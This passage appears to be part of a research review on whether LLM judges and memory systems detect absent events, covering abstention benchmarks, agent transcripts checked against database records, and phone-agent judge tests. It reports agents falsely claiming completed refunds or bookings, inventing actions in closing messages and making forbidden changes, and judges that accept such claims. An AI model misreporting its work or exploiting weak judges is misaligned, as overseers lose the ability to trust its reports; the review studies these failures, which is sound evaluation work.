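### From an open search to a named event

In these tests the model has to work out for itself what is missing, whereas an event question names it. For example, a judge asked whether the agent read out the legal notice only has to look for that notice. The method that helped in the clinical study turns "is anything missing?" into a series of questions about named facts. *AbsenceBench* may therefore overstate how hard event questions are to answer.

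Other differences make the event question harder. The judge usually has no complete version to compare with the conversation. It also has no exact wording to look for, because an agent can check a caller's identity in many ways. Fu and colleagues deleted only literal text, and they expect missing evidence or missing reasoning steps to be harder to detect.

Naming the event in the question can also mislead the judge. "Did the user back up the phone?" directs the judge to the sentence in which the assistant recommends a backup, because the two share words. The clinical judges had similar trouble with leftover text. When a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but restated in another section, both improved methods missed the omission. Deleting a step from a conversation and then asking about it by name would combine the two kinds of test, but the deletion has to be thorough. Fox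 and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because some form of the fact remained or because the note no longer read naturally.

### Questions about things the user never said

Tests of chatbot memory include questions that have no answer in the conversation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions for *LongMemEval*, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant, which is about 115,000 tokens long in the shorter version. They made 30 of these, the abstention questions, by changing ordinary questions to include a false premise. For example, "Where did I save my phone backup?" could become "Where did I save my tablet backup?" for a user who never mentioned a tablet. The correct response is that the history doesn't contain this information. An assistant that replies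 "on the external drive" implies that the tablet backup exists, which is a false positive even though the user didn't ask whether the backup took place.

LoCoMo, another test from 2024, has ten long conversations between two speakers. Of its 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, meaning that the correct response is to decline to answer. An (2026) explains in *Fidelity Before Structure* that the dataset also contains trap answers, which are tempting but wrong. The fact behind a trap answer may well appear in the conversation, but it doesn't answer the question. For instance, if one friend talks about a race she ran, the question could ask how the other friend did in hers.

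Both tests evaluate an assistant's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. But they require a model to notice that a record lacks something the question presupposes, and the record is long, unlike in the sentence experiments.

In An's tests, GPT-4o used several memory systems, which store a chat history and retrieve the parts relevant to a question. The model correctly declined only 6.5% of LoCoMo's adversarial questions with a system that stored passages word for word, and 15.0% with one that stored short extracted facts. An's explanation is that the word-for-word system retrieves the passage that the misleading question is based on, and the model then gives its content as the answer, while the sparser system more often retrieves nothing usable. The instructions also asked for a "concise, direct answer" and did not say that the model could decline.

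*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent results for *LongMemEval*. The table compares some of them (the GPT-5.6 Luna rows) with An's (the GPT-4o rows).

| What the model could draw on | Model | Abstention questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | GPT-4o | 93.3% | 11.8% |
| Retrieved passages, basic search | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 64.2% |
| Retrieved passages, An's pipeline | GPT-4o | 46.7% | 67.4% |
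| Extracted facts | GPT-4o | 43.3% | 45.4% |
| Nothing | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 6.8% |
| Most recent history that fits | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 51.0% |
| HippoRAG 2, a knowledge graph | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 71.2% |
| MilaMem, stored chat turns | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 73.2% |

A model with no memory gets every abstention question right, so these scores mean little without the results on answerable questions. Among systems with memory, the newer model abstains more reliably than GPT-4o. The five memory systems using it answered 23 to 26 of the 30 questions correctly. The improvement is probably partly due to the model, but the prompts and memory systems also changed. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the gaps between the five systems are too small to interpret.

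*HEAMS* also includes BEAM, a test with histories of 100,000 to a million tokens, on which GPT-5.6 Luna did worse. With HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem, the two best systems at every length, it answered 51 to 61% of the abstention questions correctly. Goel and colleagues left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which ask about things nobody said. The developers of Mem0, a widely used memory system, also left them out, and its published LoCoMo score covers only the other four categories. A high LoCoMo score may therefore not cover the adversarial questions at all.

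### How graders go wrong

Scoring these questions correctly depends on which answer the grader is given as the reference. For ordinary questions, a grading model usually compares the response with a reference answer. *EdgeMem* (2026) prints one grading prompt that tells the grader to be generous and to accept a response that "touches on the same topic" as the reference. If an evaluator uses LoCoMo's trap answer as the reference, the grader will pass responses that assert the trap and fail those that correctly decline, so the system that falls for the trap most often will get the highest score.

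An avoids this by hiding the trap answer from the grader, which sees only the question, the response, and instructions explaining that the conversation doesn't contain an answer. According to An, a grader that sees the trap answer goes back to checking for a match and passes responses that assert it, though An does not report how often. Without the trap answer, the grader agreed with a human annotator on all 50 responses in a sample. Only five were abstentions, so the sample is better evidence of how the grader treats wrong answers than of how it treats correct refusals.

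Lenient grading also affects answerable questions. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit by Penfield Labs in which a model grader accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers to LoCoMo questions.

Scoring by fixed phrases removes the need for a grader but can count correct refusals as failures. Of the 446 adversarial questions, 444 have no reference answer, and for these *EdgeMem* accepts only the exact reply "Not mentioned in the conversation." This rejects every trap answer, but also every refusal worded differently. *The Price of Safety* (2026) also scored by phrase, searching responses for a range of refusal phrases. An outside annotator then read 52 of the 55 responses that the search had counted as failures. Seventeen of them, about a third, were refusals, though many responses were identical and the 17 included only three distinct texts. The annotator found no errors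 among 56 responses that the search had counted as refusals.

### Wrong answers and missing refusals

An accurate system can still be bad at abstaining. In July 2026, Spencer compared memory systems on invented users' chats and emails, which covered up to nine weeks. He generated the facts before the text, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's reading of the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

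The most accurate system got 132 of 972 answers wrong. In 124 of those cases (93.9%) it gave a specific wrong answer, and in the other eight it declined to answer when it should have answered. The least accurate of the four memory systems made 263 errors, of which 165 (62.7%) were specific wrong answers. Spencer describes the specific errors as confident, but he classified them by their wording and did not collect stated confidence.

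The percentages can mislead, because the better system gave fewer wrong answers overall, on 12.8% of questions against 17.0%. However, it did not tend to decline when it was about to be wrong. When a DeepSeek model regraded everything more strictly, specific answers made up 85.4% of the better system's errors and 62.5% of the other's, but the overall rates of wrong answers converged at 23 to 24% for all four systems. The difference in how the systems fail is therefore more robust than the better system's lead in avoiding wrong answers. Most of Spencer's questions have answers, so these figures are not false-positive rates for events that never happened. They suggest, though, that someone who relies on an accurate system will seldom get a warning when it is wrong.

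An could make a model decline more often, but not without losing correct answers. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini first judged whether the retrieved text contained the answer, and declined if it did not. Correct refusals on LoCoMo's adversarial questions rose from 10.8% to about 59%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. On *LongMemEval*, the same check raised correct abstention from 53.3% to 93.3% and lowered accuracy on the other questions from 63.2% to 50.2%. Declining whenever the best retrieved passage had a low relevance score did slightly worse, because a passage can be highly relevant to a question without answering it. Similarly, in Ma and Miyao's experiment, prompts that reduced false completions also led the model to reject true statements.

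### Reasoning and abstention

The main evidence suggests that training a model to reason makes it less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. Larger models were not much better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers do not think it fixes the underlying weakness.

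This is compatible with the small gain from reasoning in *AbsenceBench*. A model looking for deleted lines always has something to produce, and extra text lets it work through the document, whereas a model facing an unanswerable question has to stop without a result. One plausible explanation for the decline is that reasoning training mostly rewards reaching a final answer. *AbstentionBench* scores only what the models write, but other researchers have examined models' internal activity to study how they choose between answering and abstaining.

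Prompting a model to reason also differs from training it to reason. When Ma and Miyao prompted Llama to consider whether an action had reached its end point, the model answered "unknown" far more often. Their prompt pointed the model to the missing result, which general reasoning training does not do.

The results above do not establish how reasoning affects newer models. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off, so its scores of 77 to 87% on the *LongMemEval* abstention questions do not show whether reasoning would have helped or hurt.

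## Agent transcripts checked against system records

In the tests described so far, the correct answers come from the wording of a sentence or from lines that a researcher deleted. When an AI agent works inside software, the software also records what changed, and a researcher can compare that record with the agent's account of its work.

Most of the studies below use *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), usually written tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, an online shop and a phone company. One model plays the customer, and the agent under test talks to it and calls tools that read or change a database, such as one that cancels a reservation. A program then compares the final database with the contents that the task specifies and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Claiming to have issued a refund doesn't change the database, so the reward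 is a reference label that doesn't depend on how convincing the agent sounds.

In the phone-company tasks, the simulated customer can also act, using 15 tools that change a mock phone and 15 that read its state. The agent may ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and a program then checks whether the phone is connected. These tasks are the most similar to the phone backup, which also takes place on the user's device.

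### Claims that the record contradicts

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the test's public leaderboard, by eight models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. A failed run can still end honestly, with the agent admitting that it can't process a refund or passing the customer to a person. Advani searched the agent's last message for set phrases to separate these runs from false successes. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" count as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed" count as signs of an honest failure. A failed run is a false success if the last message has only completion phrases, an honest failure if it has only failure phrases, and ambiguous if it has both or neither.

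| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was 30 to 35% for the two Claude models. These shares don't measure how often a model fails, so a model with a high share could still mislead fewer customers if it has few failures.

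Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, it wrote that the requested action should have worked, then informed the customer without checking the database. These passages averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. Advani concludes that reasoning does not protect against false success. But the comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would make fewer false claims without the reasoning.

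Advani suggests that telecom has so few false successes because the customer can check the phone independently and would see if the data connection still wasn't working. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can make such a check, it supplied just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in many other ways. The phrase list may also miss some telecom claims because it centres on orders, bookings and refunds. It would not match "your data is working again", for example. Missed claims can't explain much of the difference, though, because the share would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success.

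In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases, and separate programs check whether the apps are in the right state. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status and the two agent designs, out of four, that always report success when they finish. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, agents falsely reported success 1,425 times (75.8%) and correctly reported failure 454 times. By the published counts, these agents reported success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

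The AppWorld agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. False successes made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure made 37, which suggests that some agents stopped too early.

### Judges reading the transcripts

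Advani selected about 95 false successes, 105 real successes and 105 honest failures from tau2-bench to test whether a judge could catch these failures. Five models read the transcripts, answered whether the agent had completed the user's task, and gave a confidence level. The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
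|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| All agent messages removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not run | not run |

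No combination exceeded 0.65, and most scored close to chance. With about 100 runs in each class, every figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so the ranking of the prompts means little. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than the others.

With the checklist, the judge had to verify, among other things, that the agent had made every required tool call and that the results showed no errors. The checklist left Sonnet's score unchanged and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 0.056. The task specification listed the expected actions, so a judge could compare them with the calls in the transcript. Advani reports that adding the specification changed Sonnet's score from 0.640 to 0.632 and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. But the 0.640 comes from a prompt without the closing message, which the specification prompt kept. The score with the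 full transcript, which also included that message, was 0.576, so adding the specification raised it to 0.632. The specification may have helped Sonnet a little, but it did not help Llama.

The judges may also have lacked some of the evidence. Advani's classifiers, described below, read transcripts in which each tool result is cut off after 300 characters, and the paper does not specify whether the judges read the same shortened text. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that tool results in new runs on this benchmark averaged 976 characters in the retail domain and 663 in the airline domain. If the judges read the shortened text, many results would have been cut off before the relevant field.

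### Confident closing messages

Advani attributes the low scores to judges treating confident closing language as evidence of completion. On GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, runs with completion phrases got scores 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs with failure phrases.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to cover the whole test set, including real successes, which a judge should rate as completed. If every real success contained completion phrases, a perfect judge would give the real successes a failure score of 0 and the 95 false successes a score of 1, an average of about 0.48 across the two groups. It would give the honest failures a 1, so the gap would be about 0.53, larger than the one Advani measured.

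Comparing only the failed runs removes this problem. The judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, with an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.30 across the 25 combinations of judge and basic prompt. They clearly rated completion as more likely when the agent claimed it. But these figures can't show how many false successes the judges accepted, because a judge that correctly rejected every run, with 99% confidence after an admission of failure and 90% after a false claim, would also have an AUROC close to 0.

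In a small experiment that tests the cause more directly, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. The rewritten messages led both judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, to change a correct no to a false positive in 11 of 45 cases each (24%).

When Advani removed the confident closings, the judges' performance changed by between −0.02 and +0.08. It should have improved much more if the closings were the main obstacle. Real and false successes tend to end in the same way, so a judge that relies on the ending can't separate them. Without the ending, a judge has to use the tool calls and results, and these judges mostly failed to do that. Confident language explains why they believe false successes more readily than honest failures, but it only partly explains why they can't tell false successes from real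 ones.

Newer judges on a different task showed no such effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had judges decide whether an agent's code change fixed a software bug, and used the project's own tests as the reference label. Li randomised whether the judge's input included the agent's final message, in an experiment with 21 agents and 100 bugs. Including the message did not raise false acceptance for GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two results are compatible, because a judge of code can inspect the fix itself, whereas a customer-service judge has to connect a claim with a tool call many turns earlier.

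*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) takes a scripted support agent that follows every rule and introduces at most one fault per run. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, acting as the judge and told to check each step, detected all 200 faults confined to the agent's actions, including every refund issued without the required eligibility check. It flagged none of the 100 faultless runs. In another 50 runs, the agent's actions were correct but its reply ended with a sentence making an invented claim, and the judge caught only nine of these.

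One of those sentences told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 0.92 confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, its reasoning discussed the invented sentence and accepted it. Checking each recorded step evidently doesn't ensure that each claim matches a recorded step. However, the test used only four sentences and one small model from 2024. The model caught one of the sentences, an apology involving a voucher, in all eight runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. Nobody asked it directly whether the agent had cancelled a subscription.

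### A comparison in which every run failed

Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, using 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges saw the sequence of app calls, with or without the task instruction, and answered whether the agent had completed its task. GPT-4o's best AUROC was 0.537, which Advani presents as near-total failure compared with a trained classifier's 0.953.

But none of these 200 agents completed its task. A perfect judge would answer no every time, and if it did so with equal confidence, its AUROC would be 0.5. A judge that guessed would also score about 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.537 could therefore come from an excellent judge or a useless one, so the AppWorld figures alone do not show that judges fail.

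Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 with the calls alone, 0.289 with the task instruction, and 0.274 with a warning that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires changes. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate the honest failures as worse than the false successes, and this tendency grew across the three conditions. Advani takes this as a sign that judges mistake long, complex sequences for completed work. The honest failures may also simply have looked worse, since these agents often repeated the same order or started again after reporting. The published scores don't show whether the judge accepted the false successes or rejected both groups and was surer about the obvious failures.

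The classifier was instead trained to distinguish agents that falsely reported success from agents that admitted failure. Its 0.953 therefore shows that the pattern of calls predicts what an agent will report, but not that the classifier can recognise an unfinished task, because this comparison included no finished tasks. Advani would have needed to include real successes to test that, as on tau2-bench.

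### Simple classifiers

The tau2-bench classifiers separated false successes from real ones. The simplest counts each word and word pair in a transcript, emphasizes those that are rare in other transcripts, and learns a weight for each from labeled examples. It scored 0.849 when the training and test sets shared no tasks. A version using decision trees scored 0.825, and a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.827. The decision-tree version takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

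The classifiers had an easier task than the judges. They trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no examples. The labels also gave the classifiers a cue, because a false success must contain a completion phrase and no failure phrase, while a real success can end in any words. The decision-tree version relied most on the features "has been" and "successfully".

Advani checked for this circularity by hiding the 30 strongest features, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and by removing the closing message, which still left it at 0.924. So the classifiers were not just reproducing the phrase search. But the first check split the runs randomly, so the same task can appear in both training and testing. A classifier can then learn which tasks agents usually fail instead of what a false success looks like.

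Classifiers can also exploit the mix of domains. Telecom runs make up 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones. If the test data kept these proportions, a rule that ranked every telecom run as less likely to be a false success than any other run would score about 0.71 without reading any messages. The classifiers' scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83.

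Advani also compares the two methods as filters for human review. If a company reviews the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the decision-tree classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The precision figures show that these percentages come from different pools. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, which is 5% of its pool. If that 5% was 72% of the false successes, they made up about 7% of the pool, the same as their share of all real and false successes in the corpus. The judge's precision was 58%, so the same calculation puts false successes at about 45% of its pool, close to their share of the judges' test set.

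When nearly half the runs in a pool are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most about 21% of the false successes, even with perfect flags. The judge's 13% therefore isn't comparable to the classifier's 72%, but correcting the comparison barely helps the judge. At that setting, the judge flagged about 13% of the false successes and 8% of the real ones. In a pool with 7% false successes, those rates imply that reviewing 10% of the runs would find about 15% of the false successes. The classifier is still better, and Advani also reports 0.834 for it on the judges' test set, where the best judge got 0.640. Even so, half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

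### What a failed run proves

The reward shows that the task failed but does not identify the missing step. In one of Im's runs, an airline agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the rules did not allow it. The database no longer matched the specification, so the reward was 0. If such an agent ends with "your reservation has been cancelled", Advani's method labels the run a false success, but the statement is true. A judge that answered yes to "Did the agent cancel the reservation?" would be right.

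These cases may not be rare. In Im's runs without added safeguards, 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs contained a change the agent should not have made. Im's agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are weaker than Advani's models, so the rates in the leaderboard runs could be lower. A run can also fail because the agent changed the right reservation in the wrong way. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), success on tau2-bench requires the right communications as well as the right database state, so an agent may issue a refund correctly but fail because it did not tell the customer something it had to.

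Advani had a human reader check the labels on 200 failed runs, and the reader agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time. But the reader classified how the agent ended the conversation, which doesn't establish that the claimed action was missing from the database. In the published phrase list, "has been" also counts as a completion claim whatever follows it, so "your request has been declined" would match. The reader rejected only eight of the 100 false-success labels, so this flaw probably affects few labels.

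Nobody measured how well a person would do at the judges' task, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the judges. Im's study gives a rough idea. Two annotators read 120 transcripts together with the company's rules and the agent's tool calls, and they initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of them. After they resolved their disagreements, the benchmark's reward matched their labels for an estimated 82% of all runs. In another 11% of all runs, the benchmark failed an agent that the annotators considered correct, and in the remaining 7% it passed one that they considered wrong. A judge that gave the same labels as these annotators would therefore be marked wrong on about 18% of runs.

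### Newer judges

Advani's judge models date from 2024 and 2025, and no published study appears to have run 2026 models on the same transcripts. Im comes closest, with 2,160 new runs on the airline and retail tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 runs that the reward scored as failures. When it judged a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so random variation can't explain the errors.

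Measured against the human labels, the later GPT-5.6 Sol judged about 30% of the failed runs to be correct, compared with about 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. But it also rejected about 23% of the correct runs, compared with about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The false-positive rates cover all failures, including those the agent admitted, so they don't show how well Sol would handle false successes alone.

The annotators also identified 11 runs with a forbidden change and 55 that were entirely correct. Im gave each judge the full transcripts, with and without the company's rules.

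| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the rules | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rules | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check of the record | 0 | 2 |

When its prompt included the rules, Sol stopped accepting forbidden changes but also rejected most of the correct runs, so its perfect score in the middle column reflects general strictness. The simple check only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place. It requires knowing in advance whether a change should occur, and it can't tell a correct change from an incorrect one, so it caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a wrong decision about changing data.

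Most of these errors concern whether an action was permitted, but some are closer to the question of whether an event occurred. The judge passed two retail runs that Im traced, even though a faulty safeguard kept rejecting legitimate requests and the required change never took place.

Li tested four of the newest judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from an older version of the benchmark. All four made different errors for the two agents, even on the same tasks with the same outcome. One judge ranked the agents in the wrong order, despite a nine-point difference in their rewards, because it penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the reward. A judge can therefore disagree with the system record by applying a stricter standard, without accepting a false claim.

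On the coding tasks, the three judges with complete results still accepted many failed fixes, with a median false-positive rate across 35 agents of 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. The rates were higher for stronger agents, even when Li compared failures on the same bug. If the same holds for customer service, a judge could become less reliable as a company upgrades its agent. But these judges saw only the bug report and the proposed change and couldn't run the tests, so a wrong verdict doesn't necessarily mean that they overlooked evidence they were given.

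Judges catch some false claims. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a reservation page it had never captured, added the supposed flights to a real calendar, and told the user the booking was complete. The judge noted that the agent had not met the criterion. The study reports that its judge could generally identify such cases from the tool calls, but gives no error rate.

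### Correct outcomes with missing steps

An agent can earn a successful reward without completing every step. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that refunds a full-price order without first checking eligibility leaves the same refund on record as one that checks, so the final state can't show whether the check took place.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that the older benchmark had counted as successes. They used GPT-5 as the judge, giving it the company's rules, the expected outcome and the whole transcript, and had it check six requirements. GPT-5 marked 27% of its own successes as breaking at least one requirement, compared with 76 to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. The figure for Kimi-K2-Thinking was in between.

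Those percentages are much higher than the share of runs with a missing step, because several of the requirements concern what the agent said. A run would count as a violation if the agent performed every action correctly but misstated the baggage allowance. The requirement closest to checking whether an event occurred is that the agent's claims match its tool calls. On the airline tasks, breaches of this requirement accounted for 19% of GPT-5's violations, 15% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. In a typical case, the customer agreed to be transferred to a human colleague, but the agent never called the transfer tool. Missing steps can also fall under the policy compliance rule, which covers required checks that the agent skipped.

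Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge, GPT-5, had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. GPT-5 did far better than Advani's judges, perhaps because it had the expected outcome and was asked specifically whether claims matched actions. But this result measures only the precision of its flags. Cao and colleagues did not read the runs it passed, so its false-positive rate on missing steps is unknown.

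One of the flagged runs shows that the reward can be a poor guide to whether an event occurred. A simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket because of a family emergency, which the rules did not allow. The agent refused, found another flight and asked for confirmation. The customer replied "Yes, please go ahead and book it", but the same message contained the signal that ends the simulation, so the agent had no chance to book the flight. The task required the database to stay unchanged, so the benchmark counted the run as a success and would have counted it as a failure if the agent had made the booking.

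## Phone agents and a deployed ordering agent checked by human reviewers

Some tasks leave no record that a program can easily check. If a user asks a phone agent for the nearest car park, the evidence is a map shown partway through the run, and someone has to look at it to check the agent's choice. Researchers therefore also compare judges' verdicts with those of people who review recordings. A recording usually contains a screenshot for every step and the agent's taps, typing and reasoning.

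*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of this kind, with 1,302 recordings of agents using websites. Experts labeled each run as a success or a failure, and the researchers tested 12 judges against the labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. In one such failure, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, reported that it had found it, and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim as fact.

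### Thirty judges of phone recordings

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published MobileJudgeBench, a similar test for phones. It has 931 recordings of four agents attempting 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labeled each recording independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. They judged 492 recordings to be successes and 439 to be failures.

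Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges by combining six judging methods with five models. Five of the methods come from earlier benchmarks, and the sixth is a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots. Accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9%. The best judge used the simple prompt with Gemini 3 Flash. On every model, the simple prompt came within 1.2 points of the best method.

The false-positive rates vary much more, from 6% to 40%. They can be calculated from the published balanced accuracy and true-positive rates. The table compares two of the models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

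| What the judge works from | GPT: accuracy | GPT: successes accepted | GPT: failures accepted | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: successes accepted | Qwen: failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, up to 48 screenshots | 90.8% | 95% | 14% | 85.7% | 92% | 22% |
| All screenshots, with taps marked | 90.6% | 96% | 15% | 80.1% | 98% | 40% |
| Mainly text | 88.2% | 89% | 12% | 84.6% | 91% | 23% |
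| Last screenshot and a summary of the steps | 82.8% | 75% | 9% | 84.9% | 95% | 27% |
| Each sub-goal checked separately | 78.1% | 64% | 6% | 80.0% | 82% | 22% |
| Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4% | 62% | 7% | 81.5% | 83% | 20% |

Qwen accepted more of the failed runs than GPT-5-mini with every method. The method also mattered, since GPT-5-mini accepted 15% of failed runs when it saw all the screenshots but 6% when it checked each sub-goal separately. Accuracy reflects little of this, since Qwen with all the screenshots and GPT-5-mini with separate sub-goals are only two points apart in accuracy but have false-positive rates of 40% and 6%.

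Precision in this test ranged from 73 to 92%, much higher than on the web tasks, but this doesn't show that phone runs are easier to judge. Precision also depends on how often runs succeed, and 53% of the phone runs succeeded, a higher share than in most of the web tests. A judge that accepts 83% of successes and 15% of failures would have a precision of 86% on the phone recordings, but 70% where only 30% of runs succeed.

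### Errors that nearly every method made

To find errors that did not depend on one prompt, Wang and colleagues collected the recordings that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. Qwen had 71 false positives and 7 false negatives among its 78 recordings, while GPT-5-mini had 18 false positives and 30 false negatives among its 48. Which type of error is more common therefore depends on the model. However, 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 false positives were also among Qwen's 71, so the two models largely share the most persistent false positives, though Qwen has many more.

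Wang and colleagues attributed the false positives to three causes. Two raters classified a sample of 30 errors, which included both false positives and false negatives, and agreed on 29.

Screens that looked right account for 17 of Qwen's false positives and 8 of GPT-5-mini's. In one task, the agent had to search for flights from Hong Kong to London on 31 August and say which was cheapest. It reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight.

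Missed constraints account for 27 of Qwen's errors and 5 of GPT-5-mini's. An agent that was asked for the nearest car park opened one from the search results, and no judge checked whether another was closer. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a similar run that two of three judges passed, even though a map shown 18 steps before the end included a closer park than the one the agent chose.

Partial completion accounts for another 27 and 5. In one task, an agent had to create a note with a given name and text. It typed both correctly but never saved the note, so no file existed. Judging this a success is the visual equivalent of reading "was writing a note" as "wrote a note". However, the judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded, and they might have noticed the missing step if asked directly whether the agent saved the file.

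GPT-5-mini's most common type of false negative came from relying too much on the last screenshot. For example, when an agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, the judges missed the earlier evidence. Showing the judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points on the four models tested, mostly because the judges recognised more successes. The true-positive rate rose by 6 to 13 points, while the false-positive rate changed by between −5 and +1 points, so the extra screenshots evidently did much less to stop judges from accepting failures.

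With the simple prompt, the judge also rated its confidence as high, medium or low. On every model, it rated 95 to 100% of its verdicts "high" and none "low", so the rating was almost useless for finding errors. Agreement between methods was more informative. Wang and colleagues got 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall by accepting a run if at least three of the six GPT-5-mini methods passed it. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

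Judges also accept failed runs from some agents more often than from others. With the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of the failed runs by the agent built on GPT-5-mini, but only 10.7% of those by other agents. A judge's favouritism towards its own model explains at most part of this gap, because judges built on the other four models also accepted the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs more often, by about 16 percentage points. GPT-5-mini was the most successful of the four agents, so the result resembles Li's finding that judges accept more failed code fixes from stronger agents.

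### Mistakes in the human labels

People miss failures too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators label 106 web runs, then showed them the verdict and reasoning of the team's judge, the Universal Verifier. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, though some may have deferred to the judge. The team also reviewed 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labeled as successes and, applying its own guidelines, considered eight of them failures.

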